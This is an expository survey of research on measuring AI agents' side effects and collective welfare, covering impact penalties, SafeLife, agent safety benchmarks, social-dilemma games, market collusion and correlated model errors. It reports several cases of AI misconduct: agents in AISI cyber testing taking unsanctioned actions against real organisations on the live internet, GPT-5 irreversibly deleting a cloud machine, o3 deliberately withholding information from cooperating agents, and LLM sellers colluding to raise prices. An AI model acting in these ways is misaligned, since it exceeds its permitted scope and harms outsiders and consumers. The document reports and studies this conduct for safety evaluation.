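Penalising an agent for changes from the starting state, the obvious baseline, gives it a reason to stop other people from changing the world. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible. With this baseline, agents given either penalty took the sushi off the belt, although they could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching it.

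A designer can solve that problem by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents with the discounted relative reachability penalty took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

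Turner and colleagues address this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, this stepwise baseline handles delayed effects poorly. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The same problem arises in Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, where the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount they used in their experiments.

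The remedy is to simulate both branches further ahead, with the agent idle in each, and compare the results. This requires a predictive model of the world. It also doesn't help when doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats would incur no penalty.

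With the stepwise baseline and this look-ahead, both penalties produced the desired behaviour in all three of Krakovna and colleagues' main gridworlds. Turner and colleagues tested seven agents on five boards, and only the one that combined the stepwise baseline, look-ahead and a penalty on gains as well as losses passed every test. The version of relative reachability they tested used the do-nothing-throughout baseline and penalised only losses. It failed two of the tests, but they expected it to pass with their design choices.

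These results are better evidence about which designs fail than about which will work. The researchers built each board to bring out one fault, and most of the agents had a perfect model of their board. Krakovna and colleagues also chose, for each penalty and board, the value of $\beta$ that did best on a hidden score for the designer's true preferences, which nobody has outside a simulation.

### SafeLife and after

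Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible in any large environment. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described side effects as a large unsolved problem and said both measures needed more research before they could work in such environments.

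*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) takes up this challenge. Its agents earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns of cells. The side-effect score, which the agents never saw, measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The method used one goal instead of many random ones, and that goal came from a small neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

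| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The last row is the most impressive, because that task changes by itself. A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the static tasks, though it earned less reward. In the changing task, it usually left the agent wandering and earning nothing. But the improvement from attainable utility preservation was uneven and depended on the settings. Side effects tended to rise as the agent trained on more environments, and with a large enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. The researchers also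 scored the agents on the same environments they had trained in, so the table provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

The idea is still used, with modifications. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This gives a statistical guarantee that the original method lacked, but someone now has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

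### Counting bad actions instead

Benchmarks for language-model agents mostly measure side effects more directly, by counting irreversible actions, actions outside the permitted scope, and damage to things such as files and accounts.

These counts don't require modeling every possible future, but they bring back some of the old problems. A count of irreversible actions treats a command that deletes one file the same as a command that deletes a thousand. A scope count replaces the baseline with a set of permissions, so it depends on how carefully someone wrote them, and it includes harmless violations. Checking for damage usually means comparing the final contents of files or accounts with what they should contain. That works well in a test environment where only the agent makes changes, but much less well in a shared one.

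*TheMCPCompany* (2025) shows that a completion benchmark can leave such events out of its score. Some of its tasks give agents access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and on one of them GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion. The benchmark mainly measures whether agents finish their tasks, and the paper gives the deletion as an example in its discussion of limitations. *SEAM* (2026) measures harm directly. Its tasks look harmless but contain an everyday hazard, such as an allergy or a drug interaction, that the agent can detect only by combining two facts. Each task has a harmless version for comparison, and the benchmark scores agents from logs of their actions, without using a language model as a judge.

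In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted the unsanctioned actions that agents took during its own testing. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

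The share of runs in which a model overstepped is a better basis for comparison here than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent and so weren't independent. Mythos 5 accounts for 89% of the actions, but it also had more runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, 43 against 35. It overstepped in nine of its runs (21%), compared with one (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs. Neither measure reflects severity, which AISI assessed separately for each action. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

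These rates also don't describe ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope, although agents also overstepped in runs without that fault. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The count was still useful as a warning. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after restricting internet access more tightly and adding live monitoring.

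### Coverage and agreement among safety benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only three have effects on the environment and the wider ecosystem as a main subject, and all three test simulated household robots. This count somewhat understates the coverage of side effects, because the paper classes accidental file deletion as tool misuse, which is a main subject of five benchmarks. Even so, digital harms beyond the agent's immediate task get little attention.

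Only two of the 40 benchmarks weight harms by severity. In the rest, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account. Twenty-four measure safety without measuring useful work, so an agent that does nothing can get a perfect score, much like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving. ST-WebAgentBench avoids this by counting a web task as complete only if the agent also followed the accompanying policies. On average, this requirement lowers the completion rate by more than a third.

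Li and colleagues also ran twelve recent models on four of the benchmarks to see whether they ranked the models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, so they found no evidence of agreement. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on AgentHarm but failed every attack on AgentDojo.

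The W figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers the eleven models with complete results, and ten of them tied with a perfect score on one of the four benchmarks, so that benchmark hardly ranked them. The benchmarks also test different dangers. One covers harmful requests, two cover hidden instructions, and one covers breaking rules to hit a target. None is mainly about side effects on the surroundings. The comparison therefore gives good reason not to treat a high score on one kind of safety test as evidence of safety in general, but it can't show whether two benchmarks of side effects would agree.

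Raw rates are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues contrast ToolEmu with OpenAgentSafety. In ToolEmu, a language model imitates the tools, and the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. In OpenAgentSafety, agents use real tools, and they behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where unsafe behavior was possible. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to realism, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks and definitions of failure. For a similar reason, *SEAM* does not compare its harm rates with those of other benchmarks. It compares only how much each benchmark's rate changes when the instructions state the danger openly.

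## Measuring collective welfare when many agents interact

A group of agents can do badly even when none of them breaks anything. If a hundred companies' agents share a free data service, each may send only slightly more requests than it needs to, and the service slows down for all of them. Each agent's side-effect score would be close to zero. Researchers study this kind of harm by having groups of agents play games simple enough that the best possible result can be calculated, then measuring how far short of it the group falls.

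### A game in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off

In the public goods game, each of six players has one token and either pays it into a common pot or keeps it. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all six players, including those that paid nothing. In general, when $n_c$ of $n$ players pay and the organiser multiplies the pot by $k$, player $i$ receives

$$\pi_i = \frac{k\,n_c}{n} + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ keeps its token}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ pays.}\end{cases}$$

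A player who pays in a token gets only a third of a token back from it, so keeping it leaves the player two-thirds of a token better off, whatever the others do. If all six keep their tokens, each ends with 1 token, instead of the 2 each would have had if all had paid. Game theorists call paying "cooperating" and keeping "defecting".

Welfare efficiency is the total benefit a group achieves as a share of the most it could have achieved. Six defectors end with 6 tokens out of a possible 12, which is 50%, a flattering score for a complete failure to cooperate. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, therefore subtract the worst possible total first:

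$$E = \frac{W - W_{\min}}{W_{\max} - W_{\min}}.$$

Here $W$ is the group's total payoff. Universal defection now scores 0% and universal cooperation 100%. If three players pay and three don't, the total is 9 and the score is 50%. In this game, the score always equals the share of players who pay.

The price of anarchy, which the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, evaluates a game's rules rather than its players. It is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for everyone to defect, so the price of anarchy is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. A designer can calculate it before any agent has played, but it can miss things that affect how agents behave. With twelve players, for example, it is still 2, even though the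 gain from defecting rises from two-thirds of a token to five-sixths because each player gets back a smaller share of what it contributes.

### Hundreds of agents with strategies written as code

Asking a language model for every move becomes expensive in a large group, so Willis and colleagues have the model write each strategy only once. The model receives the rules and an attitude, such as "prosocial" or "selfish", describes a strategy in words, and then writes it as a short program that chooses between cooperating and defecting. Hundreds of these programs can then play each other, and anyone can read them before they run.

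Besides the public goods game, the programs play two others. In the collective risk game, the group averts a disaster if at least half of the players pay into a fund. Everyone then receives 2, and those who didn't pay also keep their own 1. In the common pool game, the players harvest a resource that grows back, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. The stock recovers fully each round if everyone cooperates, but is gone after the first round if everyone defects.

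Willis and colleagues simulate "cultural evolution" to find out which programs people might end up using. In the February 2026 version, 512 imaginary users each began with one of six models and one of two attitudes, and played in randomly drawn groups of 4 or 64. The 64 users with the highest payoffs then kept their choices. Each of the others copied another user's model and attitude, with higher-payoff users more likely to be copied. Each copied choice then had a one in ten chance of changing at random. The simulation ran for up to 200 generations. The latest version uses newer models and varies how strongly a difference in payoffs leads one user to copy another.

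The table gives the welfare efficiency of the populations at the end.

| Game | Groups of 4, February | Groups of 64, February | Groups of 4, latest | Groups of 64, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 20% | 12% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 52% | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 73% | 5% | 91% | 15% |

Large groups did worse than small ones in every game and in both versions, partly because each player has less effect in a large group. Under the rules of the common pool game, a lone defector lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four, enough for the others and the defector itself to notice, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. Small groups also help cooperation spread, because some will contain only cooperators by chance, and these cooperators then earn more than most other users and attract imitators.

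The scores are harder to compare across games. Large groups scored 23% in the collective risk game and 4% in the public goods game, but the 23% doesn't show that they were averting disasters. The lowest possible total in the collective risk game comes when a group falls one payment short of averting the disaster, because its payments are wasted. With the payoffs in the February version, a group of 64 in which nobody pays would score about 24%.

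The February version also claimed that newer models tend to produce worse results for society than older ones when users ask for selfish behaviour. In the public goods game, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies earned the lowest possible payoff, while groups of DeepSeek R1's did well. However, some of the older models may have produced better results only because they followed the instruction poorly. Mistral 7b, for example, wrote much the same strategies whether the prompt asked for collective or exploitative behaviour. The latest version drops the claim and covers three recent small models, with no older ones for comparison.

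The winners also changed. In February, exploitative Claude strategies won all 100 public goods simulations for each group size. But in a robustness check in the latest version, selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini made up 66% of the population in large public goods groups, and Claude's made up only 6%. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion about group size much better than a ranking of developers.

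### Why agents miss the best outcome

You can't tell from a low efficiency score whether the agents were selfish, short-sighted or bad at the game. Some of the strategies that GPT-5 Mini wrote for Willis and colleagues' collective risk game assumed a rota, in which even-numbered players contribute in even rounds. The prompt had ruled this out, because players could not communicate to agree on one. The programs "punished" other players for not following the rota, and groups of 16 or more did catastrophically badly.

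*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) separates selfishness from short-sightedness by calculating what selfish but patient agents would have done. Four copies of a model each play an electricity user with solar-style daytime surpluses and night-time demand, and all four share a reserve. Each agent's instructions are to keep its own power on. They include a warning that heavy use of the reserve can harm everyone later, but no request to preserve it. The agents cannot talk to each other.

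The reserve replenishes itself by an amount that depends on how full it is. With $S$ kilowatt-hours in a reserve that can hold $K$, the daily gain is

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right).$$

The gain is largest, at $rK/4$, when the reserve is half full. The reserve held up to 60 kWh, and the four agents together needed 11 kWh a night from it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the rate $r$, so the peak gain ranged from 13.75 kWh, which was more than enough, down to 9.17 kWh, which was less than the agents needed.

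When the peak gain covered demand, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve at least half full or very close to it. When the peak gain fell short of demand, all three drew the reserve down. At the slowest rate, the reserve was nearly empty within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. Asking the models to reason longer clearly helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46% to 10%.

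The agents could have avoided this depletion by switching off some of their demand or contributing surplus power. A planner looking after the whole group would have kept the reserve healthy. Even selfish agents would have done so if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they would have drained the reserve about as badly as Grok did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers, though they note that limited planning or a poor grasp of how the reserve renews itself could produce the same pattern.

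They also call the behaviour self-defeating, but whether it is depends on how long the agents will need the reserve. By a rough calculation, living within the peak gain at the slowest rate would have meant doing without about 1.8 kWh a night, or 44 kWh over the run. Draining the reserve instead forced the agents to buy an average of 17 to 40 kWh from the grid, depending on the model, and the study counts each kWh bought as twice the loss of a kWh forgone. The two courses therefore led to similar losses over 24 rounds. Most of the loss from draining the reserve would come afterwards, since an empty reserve no longer replenishes itself. The agents didn't know when the run would end.

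*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents that have no conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model each hold information that others need to complete their tasks. An agent loses nothing by sending information, and every agent has instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks for what it needs, answers requests and submits finished work completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

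To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request on o3's behalf, o3 reached 95% of the ideal, so it knew how to ask for information and submit its work. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. They interpreted this as withholding, and found explicit decisions not to share in o3's private reasoning.

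The same reading fits o3-mini less well. When it made its own requests, it answered 95% of those it received and reached half of the ideal output. Once the system began requesting every missing piece from every agent that held it, output fell to 17%. The volume of requests may have overwhelmed an agent that had been helpful. Capability and cooperation were only weakly correlated, but with eight models, the experiment could easily have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

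### Capacity, crowding and group size

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on one number, the capacity of the shared resource divided by the number of agents. The paper's example is a group of electric cars choosing when to use a limited number of charging points. Each round, seven agents decide whether to try for a place without knowing how many places there are. If too many try, they overload the system, and the agents that held back win the round.

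The experiment has only seven agents, which run on six early language models. These models are tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model is given the number of agents that tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A separate program turns the prediction into a probability of trying. Johnson then adds sophistication in steps, first replacing identical models with different ones, then letting the agents learn from wins and losses, and finally letting them form groups with similar agents.

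In the simplest population, each agent tries for a place with a probability equal to the capacity ratio. Johnson calculated this population's results rather than running it. With one place for seven agents, the formula gives an overload in 26% of rounds, whereas the most sophisticated agents overloaded the system in 91.5%. With five places, the simple population overloads it in 36% of rounds and the sophisticated agents almost never do. The two overload rates are equal when there is room for about half of the agents. Learning agents tend to act in blocs, which is harmless unless a bloc exceeds the capacity and overloads the system.

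The comparison favours the simple agents in one respect, because their probability of trying is based on the capacity, which is information the other agents lack. A designer who can build the capacity into every device has already solved much of the problem. So the result is better evidence for telling agents the capacity than for making them less intelligent.

Overload is also an incomplete measure of welfare, since a group that never tries to use a resource never overloads it. With five charging points, the group-forming agents make only three or four attempts a round, while the simple ones make five on average. If surplus cars wait, the simple agents fill about 4.5 points a round, more than the group-forming agents. If an overload stops all charging, the simple agents serve only 2.7 cars a round. Johnson recommends diverse, learning agents for a city with seven cars and five charging points,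 but the better choice depends on whether an overload makes surplus cars wait or stops all charging.

The number of agents can change a group's behaviour even when nothing is scarce. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in pairs and each chose one of two words, with a reward for choosing the same one. Matching on either word worked equally well, so the experiment doesn't test welfare, but interaction still pushed groups towards particular words. Llama 3.1 agents individually favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

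Larger groups were also more predictable. Past a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and around 10,000 for another. To study groups that large, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every possible situation, then simulated agents from the records. A test with a dozen agents could give a misleading picture of a deployment with thousands, and nobody can tell in advance how many agents are enough.

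### Realistic stories and rules that encourage cooperation

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the games into stories about dangerous situations. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The current version has 1,535 scenarios (an earlier one had 2,009), each built on one of six two-player games. Fifteen models each played both sides, and overall they reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of cases.

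| Game | What the players face | Best joint outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, and both lose if both do | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and it is worst for both if neither does | 77% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays best, but is risky alone | 57% |
| Coordination | Both only need to choose the same option | 80% |
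| No Conflict | The same choice is best for both | 100% |

Models varied widely around the average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Selfishness does not explain every failure. In Battle of the Sexes, two copies of a model that cannot communicate may fail to match because each sees the story from a different side. Some successes came from models picking whichever option was listed first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in the Coordination game, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

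GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and judged which ones were good enough to keep. Two people sorted a sample of 30 scenarios by game type and agreed on 26. Their agreement supports the claim that the scenarios have the intended structure, but it doesn't test whether real crises resemble two-player games in which each player moves once.

Cobben and colleagues then added a paragraph to each story describing an arrangement that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across six models. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts and messages made outcomes worse. Models often pressed ahead after learning that the other side would give way, and the share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

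*CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) compares four mechanisms in over 50,000 simulated interactions among six models:

- **Repetition:** the players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to what the others did earlier.
- **Reputation:** players learn how the others have behaved before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

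Without such help, recent models consistently defected in one-off games. Mediation and contracts worked best. Repetition was much less effective when an agent's partners kept changing, as they would in most open markets.

The two studies seem to disagree about contracts because they use the word for different things. *CoopEval* uses contracts that change the payoffs so that players no longer gain by defecting. Cobben and colleagues use a contract that fixes what the players will do, and they test payments and penalties separately. An agreement that changes incentives is likely to be more robust than one that is only described to the model in a paragraph.

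CoopEval also found that cooperation under these mechanisms increased when evolutionary pressure favoured agents with higher individual payoffs. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, similar pressure mostly spread selfish strategies. Copying the agents with the highest payoffs spreads whatever behaviour the rules reward, and the same would hold if a company trained its agents to win over an audience.

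### Buyers, sellers and whose welfare counts

Markets make it harder to decide what to count. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulate a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. They measure consumer welfare, which adds up, over all completed purchases, what each purchase is worth to the customer minus the price paid:

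$$\text{Consumer welfare} = \sum_j (v_j - p_j).$$

Suppose a meal is worth $30 to a customer, and one restaurant sells it for $24 while another sells it for $18. Buying from the first gives the customer $6 of welfare, and buying from the second gives $12. An agent that buys the more expensive meal still completes its task, so a plain success rate would not measure the difference.

The strongest models came close to the best possible consumer welfare, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. When it returned more businesses, welfare fell, although extra options can't hurt a buyer that compares them properly. The agents also had a severe bias towards the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If real shopping agents behaved this way, businesses would have good reason to spend money on answering first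 rather than on better food or lower prices.

Consumer welfare leaves out the sellers. The $6 that the customer loses by choosing the more expensive meal goes to a restaurant, so total welfare may not change. Leaving out the customers is more dangerous. Suppose two sellers have costs of $5 per item, and 100 customers will each buy one item at any price up to $12. If competition holds the price at $6, the sellers make a combined profit of $100. If both charge $10, they make $500. Under a welfare score that counted only the sellers, this would look like very successful cooperation, even though the extra $400 came from the customers.

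Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market could arrive at prices above the competitive level without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models, and small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high the prices went. Other simulated sellers divided the products among themselves, which also reduces competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that agents can coordinate against the public without being told to.

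This makes cooperation an ambiguous goal for a benchmark. A mediator or binding contract could help countries limit dangerous weapons, but it could equally help sellers keep prices high. The score has to include effects on people outside the game, but most of these studies don't model any such people.

### Whether games predict real behaviour

Bare games like those in Willis and colleagues' experiments may exaggerate how selfishly a model would behave in a realistic setting. Some of the best evidence comes from Cobben and colleagues, who presented the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken in different ways while keeping the incentives the same. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of best joint outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, models in the Prisoner's Dilemma chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time.

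A realistic story also differs from a deployment, because a model that advises an imaginary minister faces no consequences, gets no follow-up questions, and can't check the facts. The model might recognise that it is being tested, too. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models and found almost none, though a model could recognise a test without showing it there.

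The cultural evolution analysis also assumes that users can see how much others earn and switch models freely. Real customers often know little about how well someone else's agent is doing, and even well-informed customers may stay with a familiar product. Few would tell an agent to be "exploitative". The instruction in the energy study, to keep one's own power on, is closer to what a customer might ask for, and it was enough to drain the reserve.

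Willis and colleagues accept much of this. One of them, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, has long advocated testing agents in simulated societies. The group says its results indicate risk and differences between models but are not precise predictions. They defend simple games on the grounds that the same conflict between private and common interest recurs in many settings, so a test that leaves out the details can apply to all of them. They also argue that models are poor at choosing individual moves in such games, which is a reason to test the strategies that models write instead. A company can inspect these strategies before release, whereas evidence from deployment comes only after harm has occurred.

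Another reason to use a minimal game, according to Flint and colleagues, is that a researcher can change only the number of agents and see what effect that has. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy reserve has a similar advantage, because they could calculate that a better outcome was possible, which no one can do for a real electricity market.

These replies justify using simulations to find risks and to compare rules under controlled conditions, but not treating 4% or 61% as an estimate of how often deployed agents will cooperate. The group-size effect in Willis and colleagues' work deserves more confidence than the percentages, because it persisted when the models and method changed, and the payoffs explain why it should occur. By contrast, the public goods score for small groups rose from 20% to 65% between the same two versions.

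A real shared service could provide a stronger test. Willis and colleagues cite a March 2025 notice in which SourceHut, a code-hosting site, complained that programs collecting data for language models were overloading it. Those programs may follow fixed rules rather than choose strategies as agents do, but the site faces the same problem of many users drawing on one limited resource. An operator could record how agents behave as their number grows, tell a random half of them how much capacity remains, and see whether that half holds back when the service is busy.

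## Measuring shared failures and loss of variety across systems

Welfare efficiency adds up everyone's benefits, so a high score can hide a few people who get nothing. Suppose three companies use software to screen the same ten good job candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them. If they reject different people, every candidate gets through at at least two companies. If all three reject the same two, those two have no chance anywhere, although each company's error rate is 20% in both cases. The example comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which calls it a systemic failure when every available system fails the same person.

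Testing each company's software separately can't reveal this. An evaluator has to run all the systems on the same people and record who failed where. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned such records into a homogenisation ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom all } k \text{ systems fail}}{e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_k},$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate of system $i$. The bottom line is the rate of total failure we would expect if the systems' errors were independent. Three systems with 10% error each should all fail 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 2%, the ratio is 20.

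Both of these earlier papers study classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), not agents. But the ratio applies to any set of systems a person might turn to.

### Reading the ratio

Systems with nothing in common can still have a ratio of 20 or more if some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard, and each of three systems gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each then has a 10% error rate, so if their errors were independent across all cases, all three would fail on 0.1% of them. But even if their mistakes are independent within the hard cases, all three fail on 2.5% of all cases, which gives a ratio of 25.

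Toups and colleagues kept independence as the baseline because how hard a case is depends on who is judging it, but they did check how far difficulty could explain the shared failures. In photographs of facial expressions, systems failed together more often when human labellers disagreed about the emotion, but they also failed together on some photographs that nearly everyone read the same way. A simple model of easy and hard cases would fit the data only if about a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average.

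The ratio also needs the raw failure rate beside it. The error rates that Toups and colleagues report for commercial systems give these ratios on four of their datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Recognise spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| AMNIST | Recognise spoken digits | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | About 200 |
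| WAIMAI | Judge whether a review is positive | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 22 |
| IMDB | Judge whether a review is positive | 14%, 22%, 48% | 4.3% | 3.0 |

AMNIST's ratio is about 40 times that of DIGIT, yet the systems fail together about 60 times as often on DIGIT. More accurate systems can reach much higher ratios because their expected rate of total failure is so small. For three systems with the same error rate $e$, the highest possible ratio is $1/e^2$, which is 100 at 10% error and 10,000 at 1%.

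This makes the ratio a poor target. In the first example, suppose each system's error rate doubles to 20%, and all the new mistakes affect people whom another system still serves. Every system still fails the same 2%, but the expected rate rises to 0.8%, so the ratio drops from 20 to 2.5 even though nobody is better off. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warned that optimising the measure directly might not lead to desirable outcomes.

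### Shared parts and commercial systems

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes systems more likely to fail the same people. Using US census data, they trained one model each to predict whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained one set of these three models on the same people's records and another set on separate samples. For each set, they divided how often all three models failed the same person by how often this would happen if the models' errors were independent. Error rates were nearly identical, but this ratio was generally higher for the models trained on shared records. The gap closed as the samples grew.

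Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on shared failures. On text tasks, the ratio was highest when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small layer on top. But in spotting earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch failed together more than models built on a shared foundation. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

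Toups and colleagues then used an audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covered eleven datasets of text, images and speech. On every dataset, total failure was more common than it would have been if the systems' errors were independent.

The audit ran from 2020 to 2022, so it also shows who gained when one system improved. On average, only about 10% of the cases that an improved system newly got right were ones that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier mistakes. Amazon's system cut its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It fixed 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that both competitors got wrong. The number of reviews that all three failed therefore didn't change, and users with no working alternative gained nothing overall.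 Part of the reason may be that cases every system fails are harder to fix.

People also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatology models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies to determine the correct answers. Both pairs agreed, rightly or wrongly, more often than independence predicts, and the doctors did so more than the models. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often than expected on the lightest, while the doctors' joint failures did not vary significantly by skin tone. Two doctors are too few to represent a profession, but the comparison is a useful check on the assumption that replacing people with software always reduces variety.

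### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published multiple-choice results from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

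Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was, then measured how much the pair agreed beyond chance. On their scale, 0 means chance agreement and 1 is the maximum. The correction doesn't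 remove the effect of questions that are hard for every model.

They also wanted to predict which pairs would fail together without testing every pair on every task. Their method uses file compression, which shortens a text by finding repeated patterns. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of one model's answer and $C(xy)$ that of two answers joined together, the distance between them is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

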